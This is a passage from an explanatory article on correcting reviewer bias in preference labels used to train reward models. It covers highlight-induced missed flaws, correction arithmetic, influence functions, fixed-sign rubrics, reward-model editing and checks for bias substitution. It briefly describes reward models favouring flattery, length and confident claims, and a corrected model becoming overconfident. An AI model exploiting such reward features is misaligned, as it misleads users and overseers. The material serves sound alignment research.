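The second average covers only the pairs with both labels and estimates how far the highlights have shifted the loss. The formula subtracts that shift. The weight w allows for differences between the two sets of answers. If the team chose the double-labelled pairs at random from the whole project, w is 1 and the team does not need to estimate it.

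The same arithmetic works for a simple percentage. Suppose reviewers who saw highlights chose a clean answer over one with a bad inference in 69% of a very large set of pairs. On 500 such pairs labelled both ways, the figure was 70% with highlights and 79% without. The highlights lowered the figure by 9 points, so adding 9 points to the large set's 69% gives a corrected figure of 78%.

Xia and colleagues tested their method by flipping 40% of the labels in existing datasets and restoring the original label on a random fifth of the pairs. In a task where models wrote positive film reviews, a model trained with ordinary DPO on all these labels beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. The corrected method raised this to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% from training on the original labels. But GPT-4o-mini had supplied the "human" labels in that task, and the flips were random, so the result doesn't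 show how well the method removes a bias towards particular flaws. The researchers also didn't compare their method with training on the restored fifth alone.

Suppose the aided and unaided labels in the example differ on 30% of the 500 pairs. The corrected estimate of 78% then has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, while the 500 unaided labels alone give 79% with a margin of 3.6 points. The correction is more precise than the unaided labels alone only if the two sets of labels differ on fewer than about 17% of pairs. People comparing AI answers often disagree more than that even when they see the same screen. Having several reviewers label each pair in both conditions and comparing their majority choices would reduce this noise.

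The method also requires every kind of answer in the large set to have some chance of appearing in the small one, or the bias for that kind remains unknown. The labels in the small set must be right too, and unaided reviewers miss many flaws. If highlights helped people catch wrong dates, correcting towards ordinary unaided labels would undo that benefit. Experts with plenty of time should therefore label the small set when the project needs judgements about accuracy, but ordinary reviewers without highlights are a better standard when it needs the views of a community.

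### Adding pairs that show the neglected flaw

If the audit shows that reviewers overlook a particular type of flaw, the team can write new training pairs in which the answer with that flaw is always the rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for features such as jargon and vagueness. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and left the preferred answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones so that the models didn't adapt only to rewritten text.

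On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery. The models had not originally favoured these features more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected them. A team should therefore measure the direction and size of a bias before correcting it.

For the penicillin answer, one new pair would contain a sound account of the fall in deaths and the same account with "Penicillin therefore accounts for all of that fall" added. This assumes the team knows what the highlighter misses and can write realistic examples. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the search by having a model describe what drives a reward model's choices and then adding suspicious features to rejected answers. It looks for features that raise the reward without improving the answer,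 so it might find a preference for confident claims more easily than a failure to notice bad reasoning.

### Tracing an error back to particular labels

Influence functions estimate how a reward model's errors would change if one training label counted slightly more. The team needs a small set of trusted labels, called a validation set, and calculates for each training label:

influence = −(gradient of validation loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's loss)

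A gradient measures how a loss changes as each model parameter changes. H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves. A positive result means giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the validation set.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence scores on 15,000 preference labels after switching 6.6% of them to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour flattering ones. A switched label scored higher than a randomly chosen unswitched label 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. About 50 validation labels were enough.

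The results depended heavily on the choice of validation labels. When the researchers used good answers that were also long, the method scored 0.20 at detecting length bias, much worse than chance. To detect the effect of highlights, the validation set should therefore contain pairs where an expert rejected an answer because of a flaw that the highlighter misses. A set full of correctly marked dates could lead the method to identify the wrong labels as harmful.

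A score of 0.80 still allows many false alarms. It might mean catching 72% of the switched labels while also flagging 28% of the others. If 6.6% of labels were switched, only about one in six flagged labels would be wrong, so the team should send flagged labels for human review instead of deleting them.

The effect of highlights is also harder to detect than the switches in this test. If highlights lower the share of correct choices from 80% to 70%, they cause about a third of the wrong labels, but reviewers can't tell from an individual label whether it is one of them. A project team can use influence scores to find labels that harm the reward model, then check the log to see whether those labels tend to come from pairs with highlights.

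Min and colleagues also simulated an expert and a less skilled labeller who gave different weight to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used influence scores to adjust the less skilled labeller's weights, which raised the share of labels that matched the expert's by 15.8 percentage points. A project could similarly use the scores to show reviewers what they overlook, but nobody has shown that real reviewers would learn as easily as simulated ones.

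### Rubrics with fixed signs

Another option is to limit what the reward model can learn from the labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a language model scores each answer on a list of separate behaviours, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The full list had 329 behaviours, and the experiments used 89 of them. In one version, the researchers fixed the sign of nearly every weight so that good behaviour could never lower the reward and bad behaviour could never raise it.

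They tested how biased labels affect training with such a rubric by having models recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. As they switched more labels to favour gender stereotypes, language models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotyped advice. With the rubric, the advice hardly changed, whether or not the signs were fixed. The rubric recorded whether an answer treated men and women differently but not which of them it favoured, so the reward model could barely represent the stereotype.

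A rubric could include the item "draws a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support" and cap its weight at zero, so that labels biased by highlights can't turn it into a reward. In the earlier worked example, highlights weakened the penalty for a bad inference until the claim's confident style outweighed it. The cap wouldn't fix that, because both weights already have the right sign. The team would have to set the size of the penalty itself, using the audit or its own judgement of how serious the flaw is.

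A rubric also works only for behaviours that it lists and that the scoring model can detect. If the scoring model misses the same errors as the highlighter, it will not penalise the bad inference, so even a very large penalty will have no effect.

### Editing a finished reward model

The methods above require retraining the reward model, but *SteerRM* (2026) changes how an already trained one computes its scores. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find those linked to formatting. It then sets these features to zero and converts the result back into internal activity before the model produces a score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also removes unwanted features from a reward model's internal representations without retraining. It distinguishes simple biases from ones that depend on context and are entangled with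 other features.

Editing a reward model might remove a general dislike of dates that it learned from false marks. Editing is less promising for unmarked flaws, because the penalty there is missing or weak, and switching off a feature can't supply one. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing editing methods apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance, while training-based methods need new data and retraining.

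### Checking whether a correction worked

A correction can replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended trivia questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so measuring only that would not have revealed the problems.

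The researchers also prove that a team can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the team knows the true quality of every answer in the set. A language model trained on the corrected reward will write different answers, and the new bias may appear only in those. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule this out.

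They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to pick the best of many answers from each. The team should then measure how the answers change in correctness, length, confidence and flattery. After correcting for highlights, it should also have people search the new answers, without seeing highlights, for the flaws that the highlighter misses. If bad inferences become rarer but vague claims become more common, the correction has only replaced one kind of flaw with another.

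### Flaws that nobody noticed

Every method that learns from labels depends on somebody having noticed the flaw. If no reviewer notices it, with or without highlights, the flawed and clean answers each win half of the comparisons. The audit then shows no difference between the two conditions, the small unaided sample provides no correction, and influence functions identify no harmful labels because the validation set contains the same mistake.

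Less extreme cases are more common. If 60% of reviewers notice a flaw without highlights and 40% notice it with them, a perfect correction restores the penalty the flaw would get if 60% noticed it. The labels still reflect the 40% who would miss it even without highlights.

New training pairs and rubrics can go further, because they let a team penalise a flaw that its reviewers overlook. But someone on the team must know about a flaw before the team can penalise it or plant it in an audit. One way to find unknown flaws is to give experts a random sample of answers without highlights, along with the original sources and far more time than a reviewer has. The team can then plant the flaws they find in the next audit.
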